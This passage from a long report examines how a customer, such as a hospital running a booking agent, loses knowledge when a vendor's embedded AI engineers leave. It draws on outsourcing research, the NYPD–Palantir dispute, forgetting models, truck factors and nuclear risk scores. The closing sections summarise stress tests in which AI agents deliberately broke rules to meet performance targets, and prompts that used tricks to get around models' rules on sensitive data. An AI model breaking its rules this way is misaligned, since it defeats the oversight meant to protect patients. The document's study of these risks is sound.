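| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium | Yes | Medium to high |
| Maintaining corporate customers' access to electronic payments | Medium | Yes | Low |
| New web portal | Low | No | Low to medium |

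Projects that needed a lot of knowledge specific to the bank generally had higher extra costs. The web portal mostly needed general technical skills, which the vendor already had. The current-account system was more than 25 years old, and few people understood it. The bank had expected the vendor to do 60% of the work, but the vendor did about 30%. If the total work was as planned, the bank's share rose from 40% to about 70%.

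The old system's documentation was enormous but had gaps. The system also applied business rules that the bank's business unit no longer knew about. Once software applies a rule every day, nobody has to remember it. In a few years, the hospital's nurses may likewise forget which messages they once insisted on seeing, even if none of them has left.

The project manager for the old payment platform said that "60 percent of the knowledge was on the paper" and that the rest was in people's heads. This is one manager's guess about one system and may not be typical, but it gives some idea of how much knowledge a client can be missing even after professional developers have documented a system for years.

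The vendor's staff at the German bank knew software but not the bank. The hospital has the opposite problem, because its staff know the hospital but not the model, and only A can tell them how the urgency filter handled their patients.

### Learning from real tasks

Krancher and Dibbern studied individual engineers rather than whole projects. Each of their five cases followed an Indian vendor's engineer learning to maintain software at a Swiss bank with over $1 trillion in assets. In three cases the bank's own staff had done the work before. In the other two, another vendor had done it, and that vendor's engineers did most of the teaching.

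The researchers divided the five handovers into 63 phases, each with its own mix of activities. For example, an engineer might spend one phase reading documents and the next fixing a simple fault with an expert's help. They rated how hard the engineer's mind was working in each phase from 0 to 1, and calculated how far this was from a moderate level:

D = 2 × |0.5 − load|

Engineers learned most when they worked on real maintenance requests and had a moderate load, so that they were neither barely working nor completely overwhelmed. Differences between the five cases explained only about 11% of the variation in learning. Adding whether the engineer had a real task raised this to 42%, and also adding the load raised it to 52%.

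These figures are less precise than they look. The researchers could rate learning in only 45 phases, and several came from the same engineer. About 94% of phases involved a real task, so the comparison depends on the few that didn't. Still, the interviews also suggested that engineers learned more by doing the work than from presentations about it.

Documents, presentations and informal explanations together were also associated with a lower load, but the engineer's existing expertise had by far the strongest association. Engineers often looked for information only after they got stuck. One said that he read the code first and contacted an expert if he couldn't understand it, which works only while the expert is still available.

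The experts also have to be willing to give up some of their work. A manager at the Swiss bank said that overworked experts sometimes felt they could do a task faster themselves. They were probably right, but when they did it themselves, the newcomer missed a chance to learn. An embedded engineer with a deadline at the next customer will be tempted to do the same.

Engineers in the two handovers between vendors seem to have learned about as well as the others. That is mildly reassuring for a customer that wants to change vendors. But a bank employee helped teach the engineer in both cases, and two engineers are too few to show much about vendors in general.

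People can easily overestimate how much someone else has learned. A project manager at the German bank said that misunderstandings came to light only when the bank asked the vendor to present its work. The manager blamed Indian culture, and the researchers largely agreed, but a representative of one vendor denied that culture was ever a problem. People in any country may be reluctant to tell a client that they haven't understood. TCS's play-back exercises dealt with this problem without relying on anyone to speak up.

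### Staff turnover and earlier experience

Handovers also fail when the person who learned the system leaves. The manager of the German bank's billing project recalled one key person at the vendor who had acquired valuable knowledge and "was gone for good". The bank's staff then had to explain everything again. Managers of all three maintenance projects had similar complaints.

Low turnover didn't guarantee low costs, however. The vendor on the current-account project reported that only 7% to 8% of its staff left each year, compared with about 30% for the Indian industry, but the project was still one of the two most expensive for the bank. The electronic-payments project was cheap even though it had a new coordinator almost every year. The vendor's project leader and another team member had worked with the bank on a related project, so they knew the bank's systems. Earlier experience may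 matter more than a stable team, although six projects are too few to separate their effects.

Some of the turnover was deliberate. One vendor started projects with experienced people from its "Centers of Excellence", who built a local team and then moved on. Another encouraged its employees to change projects to gain experience. AI labs run their embedded engineering teams in much the same way. Rotation is good for the engineers and the next customer, but the current customer has to learn what the engineers know before they leave.

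The labs may keep more of that knowledge than the customer does. *Managing Dispersed Expertise in IT Offshore Outsourcing* (Oshri, Kotlarsky and Willcocks, 2008) recommends that vendors keep track of expertise across the company, make it searchable and reuse what they have built. A lab that follows this advice could send a new engineer who knows a lot about similar deployments. The customer's staff would have no such system to search. They can also leave, and those who have learned from embedded engineers how to run an AI agent are well qualified to become embedded engineers themselves.

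### Taking work back from a vendor

Ejodame and Oshri, in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing*, examined seven cases in which five companies brought outsourced work back in-house. They found that how difficult this was depended on how specialised the work was and how closely it involved other departments.

Work was easiest to take back when the process was simple and the instructions were clear. A chemicals distributor took back a system for planning and tracking deliveries after five years, and its staff needed one day of training. A bank took back the processing of tax-free savings accounts after 11 years. It no longer had the people or systems to do the work, but it could train new people quickly because every application followed the same steps.

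The same bank had more trouble taking back the work of handling dead customers' accounts. The individual steps were easy enough for the bank to recruit non-graduates. But a customer might have had a mortgage, a credit card and life insurance, each handled by a different department, so staff had to do the steps in a different order every time. Managers found that their process maps left out too many exceptions. The bank eventually brought in the vendor's team to train its own staff.

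Checking cheques for fraud needed specialists. Written guidelines covered the known warning signs, but criminals kept inventing new tricks. For example, someone could write a cheque for £1,200 with the "1" in disappearing ink. One bank would pay out £1,200, but by the time the cheque reached the other bank it would read £200. People learned to catch such tricks mainly through experience.

Running a data centre was specialised work, closely tied to other departments. A pharmaceutical company first ran a pilot to test whether it could manage its own servers, then took the rest back gradually. Its employees needed so much help from other departments that the company warned slow departments how much money their delays were costing.

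The hospital's agent would probably be one of the harder systems to hand over. Restarting it after a fault is like planning deliveries, and a good runbook may be enough. Reading the weekend's conversations for replies that are too reassuring is more like catching forged cheques. The agent also depends on the nurses, the booking desk and the IT staff.

Clients are also less practised at receiving knowledge than vendors are. A manager at a car company told Ejodame and Oshri that suppliers were much better at "asking the right questions". This makes it much harder for a hospital to find out why A chose a setting. A specialist vendor might therefore learn more from A than the hospital's own staff would, if A's employer is willing to help a competitor.

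Nine of the 14 interviews were at one company, and the researchers spoke only to clients. They developed their explanation from these cases and didn't test it on others. They also didn't measure how well each service worked afterwards, so the study is better evidence of what made the work difficult than of which methods succeeded.

Cheque verification is the only one of these seven jobs whose main purpose is to catch something harmful. Outsourcing researchers usually study cost, service quality or learning, and rarely safety. The German bank noticed poor quality in five of its six projects because users were waiting for the software and could see that it didn't do what they wanted. A handover that weakened the hospital's safeguards could still look like a success when judged on cost, service quality or learning.

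### Why leaving a vendor is difficult

Dibbern and colleagues found little evidence that vendors took advantage of the German bank's dependence on them, as economists often expect vendors to do. The vendors' staff generally worked hard, and most of the extra costs arose because they didn't understand the bank. The main exception was that vendors assigned many inexperienced people and did little to limit turnover. The researchers think the vendors should have been open about this before signing the contracts. The researchers may have missed other problems, because the vendors' employees were more guarded in interviews than the bank's.

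A vendor can benefit from a client's dependence without doing anything dishonest. Suppose the hospital could save $100,000 a year for three years by moving to another firm, but would have to spend $400,000 on retraining and rebuilding. It would lose $100,000 by leaving, so it stays. Its current vendor could raise the price slightly without losing the contract. The vendor therefore has little financial reason to write down what its engineers know, because doing so would make leaving cheaper.

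*The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* (2010) reports a survey of clients that had made one of these choices. Clients facing high switching costs most preferred to stay with their vendor and least preferred to take the work back. These costs included finding and training staff, losing performance during the change, and learning to do the work in-house. Whitten, who has written about ways to reduce these costs, describes such clients as increasingly "locked in".

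Fear of losing knowledge can keep a client with a bad vendor. Alaranta and Jarvenpaa (2010), in *Changing IT Providers in Public Sector Outsourcing*, note that many clients reportedly stay even when dissatisfied. The fear is sometimes justified. Sia, Periasamy and Lim (2010), in *Switching IT Outsourcing Suppliers*, describe the "painful" experience of a large public organisation that replaced the vendor that had run its website and call centre for five years. They conclude that clients should start preparing for a change before signing the first contract.

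Clients often make themselves more dependent on the vendor by cutting their own experts. An executive at the bank that took back its savings accounts said that the bank had already outsourced "all of our capabilities" in that area. Cutting experts was part of the purpose, since a client that keeps paying them saves less money. The hospital would have the same difficulty justifying an employee whose main job is to understand the agent, because that person might appear to do very little for most of the year.

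Other incentives favour a good handover. A vendor that leaves a client helpless may lose future work from that client and from others who hear about it. The contract can also require the vendor to help, but a fixed price encourages the vendor to finish quickly, while hourly payment gives it a reason to stay longer. Five of the German bank's six contracts had a fixed price. The sixth, for electronic payments, paid for time and materials and had the lowest extra costs, but it also had the team members who already knew the bank.

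### The New York police and Palantir

Palantir, which created the embedded engineer's role, had a public dispute in 2017 with a departing client, the New York Police Department (NYPD). The department had been a customer since at least 2012, and in 2015 it was paying $3.5 million a year. Palantir's software combined arrest records, parking tickets and licence-plate readings to find connections between people and crimes. The department built its own replacement, Cobalt, partly from IBM products, and planned to switch by the beginning of July. It expected Cobalt to be cheaper and easier to use, and wanted more control over it.

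The NYPD and Palantir disagreed about the analysis that the police had produced with Palantir's software, according to BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*. In February the NYPD asked for a copy of the analysis and a way to translate it into a form that Cobalt could use. In May Palantir delivered a file but refused to provide a way to translate it, saying this would expose its intellectual property. The NYPD then asked Palantir to do the translation. Palantir sent a readable version, but the police said it contained only the data they had originally put in.

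Most of this account comes from unnamed people familiar with the dispute. Palantir said publicly that customers could always get their data and analysis in an open format. The refusal may also have been legitimate, because the form of the analysis could reveal how the software worked. Route Fifty's *NYPD struggles to move crime analysis from Palantir to home-grown system* (2017) repeated the claims without saying who was right. Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD’s Lack of Transparency* complained that the public knew almost nothing about the contract, which made it hard for outsiders to judge what Palantir owed the police.

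The NYPD's licence allowed it to keep using the old software indefinitely, so it could still look up the analysis there. But officers might have to search two systems for the same case, and Palantir would no longer provide upgrades or fix faults. A customer that leaves an AI lab but can still open its old deployment may have a similar problem, and the deployment also depends on a model that the lab may eventually retire.

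Palantir should have wanted to cooperate to protect its reputation, because it had used the NYPD to impress other potential customers and had shown its product to federal officials at the department. But a vendor's reputation suffers only if other customers find out how it treats those that leave, and most such disputes stay private. Two people told BuzzFeed News that Palantir had kept only a skeleton staff on the account in recent years, far fewer people than it had at the Los Angeles police. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a large team of embedded engineers leaves. The police were also asking for something that already existed in a file, which should have been much easier to hand over than an engineer's judgement.

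The Intercept (2026) reports that New York City's public hospital system is ending its contract with Palantir, which it has paid almost $4 million since 2023. The hospitals used Palantir's software to claim money more efficiently from Medicaid and other public programmes, partly by scanning patients' health notes. If they lose some of what they learned about billing, they may at least notice a drop in income.

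### Dependence on embedded AI engineers

AI vendors can argue that embedded engineers make their customers more capable. Amazon promises to leave customers self-sufficient, and Anthropic's engineers connect systems through a shared standard that other vendors can use. Customers may also benefit from knowledge that stays with the vendor. *Information Technology Outsourcing, Knowledge Transfer, and Firm Productivity* compared firms that outsourced IT with similar firms and found that outsourcing made them more productive, apparently partly because of their vendors' expertise. A small hospital might reasonably prefer to depend on A's employer than to run a worse agent by itself.

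Critics can reply that the vendor has little to gain from making a customer independent. Technology experts consulted by BuzzFeed News about Palantir said that software companies have little incentive to help a customer move to a rival. An AI lab earns money from both the customer's use of its model and the engineers' work, and it could lose both if the customer switched. The lab might still train the customer's staff well, since people who can run an agent themselves may find more uses for the model. But this gives the lab much more reason to teach them how to build with its products than how to replace those products.

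Dependence is also a matter of degree. The hospital might need A's employer to build a new agent, but run the existing one and change its settings without help. Being able to manage the existing agent matters more for safety. If the hospital has to wait three weeks for an engineer whenever a clinic changes its hours or a reply looks wrong, it may leave the agent running in the meantime.

Even a cooperative lab couldn't make a deployment fully portable by handing over all its settings. The NYPD mainly needed its analysis in a format that another system could read. The hospital could already read its urgency threshold of 0.35, but the same number might be far too high or too low for another vendor's filter. It would be more useful to know the reason for the number. If A had recorded that it was there to catch patients who play down serious symptoms, and kept some of their messages, the new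 vendor could test its own filter on those messages and choose a suitable threshold.

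## Measuring how much knowledge a departure removes

A customer deciding how much to spend on a handover would want to know how much knowledge it could lose. People in other fields have tried to measure similar losses. Economists have estimated how quickly factories lose know-how, software researchers have counted the files that nobody remaining on a project understands, and nuclear plants rate how hard each employee's knowledge would be to replace. These methods measure different things, so they can give very different results for the same team.

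### How fast factories forget

Factories usually need fewer hours of labour per ship or aircraft as they build more of them. The simplest way to measure a factory's experience is to add up everything it has ever built, but this assumes that a ship from three years ago is worth as much experience as one from last month. The standard model of organisational forgetting drops that assumption:

K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t)

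K(t) is the factory's stock of knowledge at the end of month *t*, measured in units of output such as ships. K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier, and q(t) is the factory's output in month *t*. λ (lambda) is the share of the earlier stock that survives the month. If λ is 1, the factory loses no knowledge and K is its total output to date. If λ is 0.9, it loses a tenth of its earlier stock every month.

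If a factory keeps a share λ of its knowledge each month, it has λⁿ of that knowledge left *n* months after it stops building. If it keeps building at a steady rate of *q* a month, its knowledge levels off at q ÷ (1 − λ), where each month's learning only replaces what the factory forgets. With a λ of 0.75, a shipyard that builds ten ships a month never accumulates more than 40 ships' worth of experience.

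Economists can't observe K directly, so they compare output with hours worked and find the λ that best explains the changes in hours per ship. Slow periods are especially informative. If a yard cuts production and then needs more hours per ship than before, economists using this model attribute the increase to forgetting.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990, *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*) studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, and estimated that λ, the share retained from one month to the next, was about 0.75. In 2000 the economist C. Lanier Benkard estimated a λ of about 0.96 for the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built in very uneven numbers from year to year.

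Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using data from the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". The new analysis also accounted for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type needs more hours per ship, and in a model that treats all ships alike, those extra hours could look like forgetting.

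| Estimate | λ per month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 0.75 | 18% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 | 78% | 61% | 17 months |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, if forgetting is zero | 1 | 100% | 100% | Never |

The percentages assume that production stops completely, and they are very sensitive to λ. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 roughly doubles what remains after a year, from 3% to 7%. The first and last rows also describe the same wartime programme, so 3% is a poor basis for predicting how much knowledge a hospital will lose.

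There is also some doubt about how much knowledge aircraft makers lose. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes a study of production costs for two airliners, the L-1011 and the MD-80, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around each strike but soon returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the production line, and the economists argue that a company loses less knowledge if its managers know how production works. But strikers come back with most of their skills, whereas A and B may never work at the hospital again.

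The model also assumes that knowledge is lost gradually and that ordinary work replaces it. But when A leaves, the hospital loses the reasons for several of the agent's restrictions in one day. Keeping the agent running doesn't bring them back, because the agent can book a thousand dialysis sessions without anyone learning why it isn't allowed to move them.

### Productivity gains and cracked hulls

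All of these estimates infer knowledge from productivity or cost, which can improve while safety gets worse. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards in the Liberty programme. Calship's output per worker rose substantially, but the rise was strongly associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures that endangered its crew. Thompson's 2001 version also concludes that part of the measured gain was achieved by sacrificing quality.

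If such a yard had later started welding more carefully, it would have needed more hours per ship, and the improvement could have appeared in the forgetting model as a loss of knowledge.

The hospital could make the opposite mistake. Suppose a new manager raises the urgency threshold from 0.35 to the filter's default of 0.5. Some patients who play down serious symptoms now get an automatic reply. Yet by any measure of productivity, the hospital has got better at using its agent, because the agent handles more messages without a nurse and the cost per message falls.

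Serious failures are also much rarer than ordinary work, so they provide less data. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 messages a month and dangerously mishandles one in 50,000. If these failures occur independently, the chance of a year without one is about 62%. If a lost safeguard doubles the failure rate, the chance is still about 38%. A year without a serious failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the hospital has kept the knowledge it needs.

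### The truck factor

Software researchers can look more directly at who knows what. One measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project. The name comes from a grim joke about developers being hit by a truck, but quitting also counts as a loss. In 1994, someone on the Python mailing list asked what would happen to the programming language if its creator, Guido van Rossum, died. Potential users had objected that it depended too much on him.

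Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, wrote a program that estimates the number from a project's version history. The program excludes code that came from other projects and merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person. It then scores how far each developer is the author of each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

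DOA stands for degree of authorship. FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else made. Developers count as authors of a file if their DOA is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest DOA for that file.

Suppose A created the file that holds the hospital agent's prompt and later changed it ten times, while B changed it four times. A scores 5.51 and B scores 3.18, so the program treats A as the only author, even though B could probably still explain the four changes B made.

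Once it has the list of authors, the program removes the one with the most files, then the next, and so on, until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The truck factor is the number of authors it has removed.

Avelino and colleagues ran the program on 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was one for 45 projects and two for another 42, so about 65% depended on one or two people. Linux had the highest, at 57. The choice of files can greatly change the result. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the program included thousands of installation recipes from volunteers, and two when it excluded them.

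The researchers also asked developers whether their project would be in trouble without the people the program had identified. They got clear answers for 57 projects. Developers of 30 agreed at least partly, while developers of the other 27 disagreed, usually because they thought somebody else could take over.

A few projects had already lost their only main author. One was PocketHub, an app that GitHub originally released. A GitHub employee had written 78% of its files, and the app was almost inactive after the company stopped maintaining it. Two other projects survived, but in one of them some problems went unsolved for a long time before a volunteer took over, and a hospital can't count on a volunteer to take over its booking agent.

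The same method gives odd results for the hospital. A knows six of the eight unwritten reasons and B knows three, with one known to both. If A leaves, only three of the eight remain, which is less than half, so the truck factor is one. But if the hospital counts the reasons for all 20 safety choices, it still has 12 of them (60%) in writing after both engineers leave, so by this standard the deployment is never in trouble.

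### Authors who no longer know their own code

The truck factor uses authorship as a stand-in for knowledge, which can overstate or understate what someone knows. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that people eventually have to return to their own old code "with essentially fresh eyes". Someone can also understand a file without having written any of it. Many teams have a colleague review each change before accepting it, and *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) shows that these reviews spread knowledge and leave fewer files at risk when people leave.

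Authorship is an even weaker guide to who understands the code when AI writes it. If A asks a coding agent to write a filter and saves the result after a quick look, the version history may name A as the author. The truck factor calculation would then include knowledge that A never had. Perhaps nobody has ever understood the filter, in which case the hospital lacks that knowledge before anyone leaves.

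Avelino and colleagues also acknowledge that their program treats all files as equally important. It does not account for how recently a file changed, although losing the author matters less if nobody expects to edit the file again. In an AI deployment, however, a permission list may go unchanged for two years and then need urgent revision because of a model update.

### Turnover at Chrome and Avaya

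A truck factor describes a project at one moment, but teams lose people repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues studied this turnover in Google's Chrome browser and in a project at Avaya, a communications company. For each quarter, they used the version history to identify which developers owned each line of code. They classed a file as abandoned once at least 90% of its owners had left.

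They then borrowed two measures that banks use for financial risk. "Knowledge at risk" at the 95% level is the loss that only 5% of losses exceed. Expected shortfall is the average of those larger losses. At Avaya, the median loss was 62% of the average because a few very large losses pulled the average up. Knowledge at risk was about three times the average, and expected shortfall was nearly four times. Chrome was also susceptible to losses more than three times its average.

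A manager who plans for the average loss would therefore be badly unprepared for the worst ones. The end of a contract with an AI lab is one of these extreme losses for the customer, but the customer can predict it.

It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021) reproduces a summary of the Chrome and Avaya study, which cites earlier findings that people who maintain abandoned code are less productive and more likely to make mistakes. Audris Mockus, one of the study's co-authors, had found in an industrial project that departures reduced quality but arrivals had no effect on it. This suggests that losing the leavers' knowledge did more damage than the newcomers' inexperience.

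How much a loss matters also depends on the team. Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies for *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* and argues that they need to adapt even well-known remedies to their circumstances. Two customers with the same number of abandoned files could therefore be in very different positions, for example if only one has a nurse who took part in every test.

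### The nuclear industry's risk score

Nuclear power plants start from the person instead of the file. The IAEA's *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006) calls the loss of experts with critical knowledge a "clear internal threat" to safe operation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sets safety standards for it. An early version of the industry's score, in slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, considered only how soon people would retire and how critical their positions were. The IAEA's 2017 guide, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, also covers transfers and other departures. Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

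total risk = attrition factor × position factor

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year | Critical knowledge with some documentation or a few other holders; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that colleagues share or documents cover; 1–2 years |
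| 2 | Fifth year | Clear procedures and good training exist; less than 1 year |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common skills; new recruits need little training |

Immediate action, such as a dated plan for training a successor, is needed when the total is 20 or more. But multiplying the factors can hide differences between cases. An irreplaceable person who will leave in the fifth year scores 10 (2 × 5), the same as someone who will leave this year but whose job has clear procedures. The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a plan for everyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their departure date. It also warns that managers tend to overrate their best performers, who may be excellent at work that others could do.

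The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility, has used the process at its three nuclear plants. The IAEA calls this a success but admits that implementation is "often a weak point" elsewhere. It gives fulfilling more than 80% of a plant's retention plans as an example of a success criterion. A plant could complete that much of the planned work and still have successors who can't do the job.

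Nearly all embedded engineers would get an attrition factor of 5, because few expect to stay with one customer for more than two years. A customer deciding which of them to debrief first therefore has to rely on the position factor, which is a manager's judgment. If the hospital gave A a position factor of 5 and B a 4, their totals would be 25 and 20, both high enough for immediate action.

Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management* (2024), a standard for the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa, uses a modified version. Managers first rate how critical a person's knowledge is and how few others have it, then look up the position factor in a grid that goes up to 4. If only one person has a piece of undocumented knowledge, it scores 4 if it is mission-critical but only 2 if it is "important". This works if managers recognise critical knowledge. B's phone calls to the booking desk look like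 good manners, so managers would probably give them a 1 or 2.

Eskom also applies the process to outside suppliers and tells managers to put knowledge-transfer requirements into purchasing specifications. The IAEA advises nuclear plants that outsource work to involve contractors in keeping and transferring knowledge. An AI customer could do the same, since rules that covered only its own staff would not apply to A and B.

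Both versions score people one at a time. For those with moderate scores, Eskom tells managers to ask whether the risk would rise if they "lost a few of these individuals". The question is useful, but the answer doesn't affect anyone's score.

### Calculating the hospital's loss

The hospital example shows why it matters who leaves together. Of the eight unwritten reasons, A alone knows five, B alone knows two, and both know one. Suppose A has a 50% chance of leaving during the next year and B has a 30% chance, and that neither departure affects the other. The chance that both leave is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The hospital loses the shared reason only in that case, so its expected loss is

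5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.15 = 3.25 reasons

But the two departures may be connected, since the same new project might need both engineers, for example. The last column of the table shows the case where B leaves only if A does, with A's chance of leaving still at 50% and B's at 30%.

| Who leaves | Reasons lost | Chance if departures are independent | Chance if B leaves only with A |
|---|---|---|---|
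| Nobody | 0 | 35% | 50% |
| A only | 5 | 35% | 20% |
| B only | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Both | 8 | 15% | 30% |
| **Expected loss** | | **3.25** | **3.40** |

The expected loss barely changes, but the chance of losing all eight reasons doubles, so the average is a poor guide to this risk, as it was at Avaya.

If the contract ends, both engineers leave at once and the hospital loses all eight reasons. Most of the increase from 3.25 to 8 comes from the departures becoming certain. Leaving on the same day also makes the loss worse, because neither engineer can pass on what the other knew. If A left six months before B, B could explain the shared reason to a successor, and perhaps learn some of A's other reasons before A went.

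The lab's staff turnover wouldn't show any of this. If A and B moved to another customer and stayed with the lab for ten more years, the lab would record no departures, but the hospital would have lost everyone who could explain its settings. The hospital might still recover some of the reasons for those settings by calling them.

A simple count also gives every reason the same weight, so the reason for the dialysis rule counts no more than the reason for not sending messages at night. If the hospital thought the dialysis rule was ten times as important as each of the others, it could give the reason for that rule a weight of 10. The expected loss would then be 14 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.15 = 7.75 out of a total weight of 17. A's own reasons would make up about 90% of the expected loss, compared with 77% in the simple count.

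The effects of a departure also arrive at different times. Three of the eight reasons are for habits, two of A's and one of B's, which stop as soon as the engineer leaves, while the stored settings keep working for a time. With a 0.5 chance that A leaves during the year and a 0.3 chance that B does, the hospital can expect to lose 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 of these habits.

To choose sensible weights, the hospital would need some of the knowledge it is trying to measure. The IT staff might give the dialysis rule a weight of 1 because it looks like an oversight, and they wouldn't give the rate limit any weight.

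## What happens to an AI deployment after the engineers leave

The morning after A and B leave, the hospital's agent books appointments as it did the day before. Unlike the laser builders, the hospital starts with a working system that it can copy exactly. Only the engineers' three habits stop at once. The rest of the missing knowledge starts to matter when somebody changes the deployment or has to work out what an alert or a strange reply means.

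An AI agent can behave differently even when its settings stay the same. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages between AI agents affect their safety, reran 192 prompts unchanged. In 14 cases (7.3%), the agent didn't choose the same action every time.

The model can also change without the customer's knowledge. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Eight publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the company's published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months, so a customer that stored only this name would have kept getting new models without changing any settings. All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, which help customers avoid this. The study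 used only public information, and the companies may tell large customers more in private.

### A model update

The hospital will eventually have to change its model anyway. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company that has over a dozen products using language models and has had to replace a retiring model roughly every 12 months. Engineers embedded for six months could easily leave before the first replacement.

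Engineer A used to check each update against old messages before it went live, but the IT staff see only a notice with a deadline and a list of improvements. Suppose the urgency filter runs on the same model as the agent. The old version gave the message "my chest feels a bit tight, probably nothing" a score of 0.41, above the 0.35 threshold, so it went to a nurse. The new version gives it 0.32, so the agent answers it. A chose the threshold by looking at the old model's scores, and it hasn't changed since.

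*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safety can change between model versions. The study tested nine newer models and their predecessors as agents on the same 40 simulated jobs, nearly half of them in healthcare and drug trials. Each agent had rules to follow and a performance target that gave it a reason to break them. A panel of AI models then judged whether the agent had deliberately broken a rule to reach the target.

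| Model family | Versions | Runs with a violation, older model | Runs with a violation, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
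| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance variation. The GPT result is probably more worrying for customers, because a customer might have decided that a model with a 6.3% rate needed only light supervision, and its successor broke the rules more than three times as often. These were stress tests, and no human checked the judges' scores, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would misbehave in a hospital.

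Small updates can be much less disruptive. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, a task that has little to do with safety. With one prompt, replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash made only 2.3% of the judgements worse, but another prompt led to far more regressions in nearly every model family.

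An update can also improve a model on average and still harm some patients. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that new versions can be more accurate overall but get cases wrong that the old version got right, and that no single measure predicted which cases. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that a newer model may apply safety rules more aggressively than its predecessor or read an ambiguous instruction differently. For example, the hospital's agent might start passing every question about painkillers to the nurses.

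If the hospital misses the deadline, the agent may keep running without reporting the failure. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied how open-source projects coped when a provider shut down a model they used. Something broke in 63% of the changes developers made after the shutdown of an Anthropic model, compared with 29% for Google and 19% for OpenAI. In 14 of the 180 changes made before or after a shutdown (8%), the software had hidden the failure. One dog-breed identification app returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the hospital's urgency filter gave a score of zero whenever its model was missing, only the list of sixty phrases would still send a message to a nurse.

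### A tidied prompt

The agent's prompt contains the rule against mentioning a test result before a doctor has discussed it, along with the note about the tumour. A year later, somebody asks an AI assistant to shorten the prompt. The assistant cuts the note because it isn't an instruction, and changes the rule to "handle test results sensitively". A and B knew why the rule had to be so exact. To their successors, the shorter prompt seems to mean the same thing, but it now allows the agent to tell a patient about a tumour before a doctor has, as long as it does so sensitively.

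A few sentences in a prompt can make a large difference to how safely a model acts. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for looking up sensitive data, such as patient records, and asked them to do things they should have refused. They tested each model with its original prompt, with a few sentences added about checking that an action was authorised, and with a few sentences added encouraging it to use its tools. They counted a run as safe if the model didn't attempt a forbidden action. The share of safe runs varied across the three prompts by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and by 57 points for the most affected.

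Most of the requests used tricks to get around the models' rules, so ordinary patients would probably cause fewer problems. But one of the sentences encouraging tool use was "Call tools proactively", and a manager could easily add something similar to make an agent more helpful.

Other safety instructions do much less. In *SafePro* (2026), adding a safety prompt reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% in a test of three models on 100 professional tasks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that safety reminders helped most models, but how much depended on the model and the type of risk. The hospital's staff therefore can't tell from reading the prompt which sentences matter. If they delete one that did very little and nothing goes wrong, they may be less careful about deleting the next.

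### A widened permission

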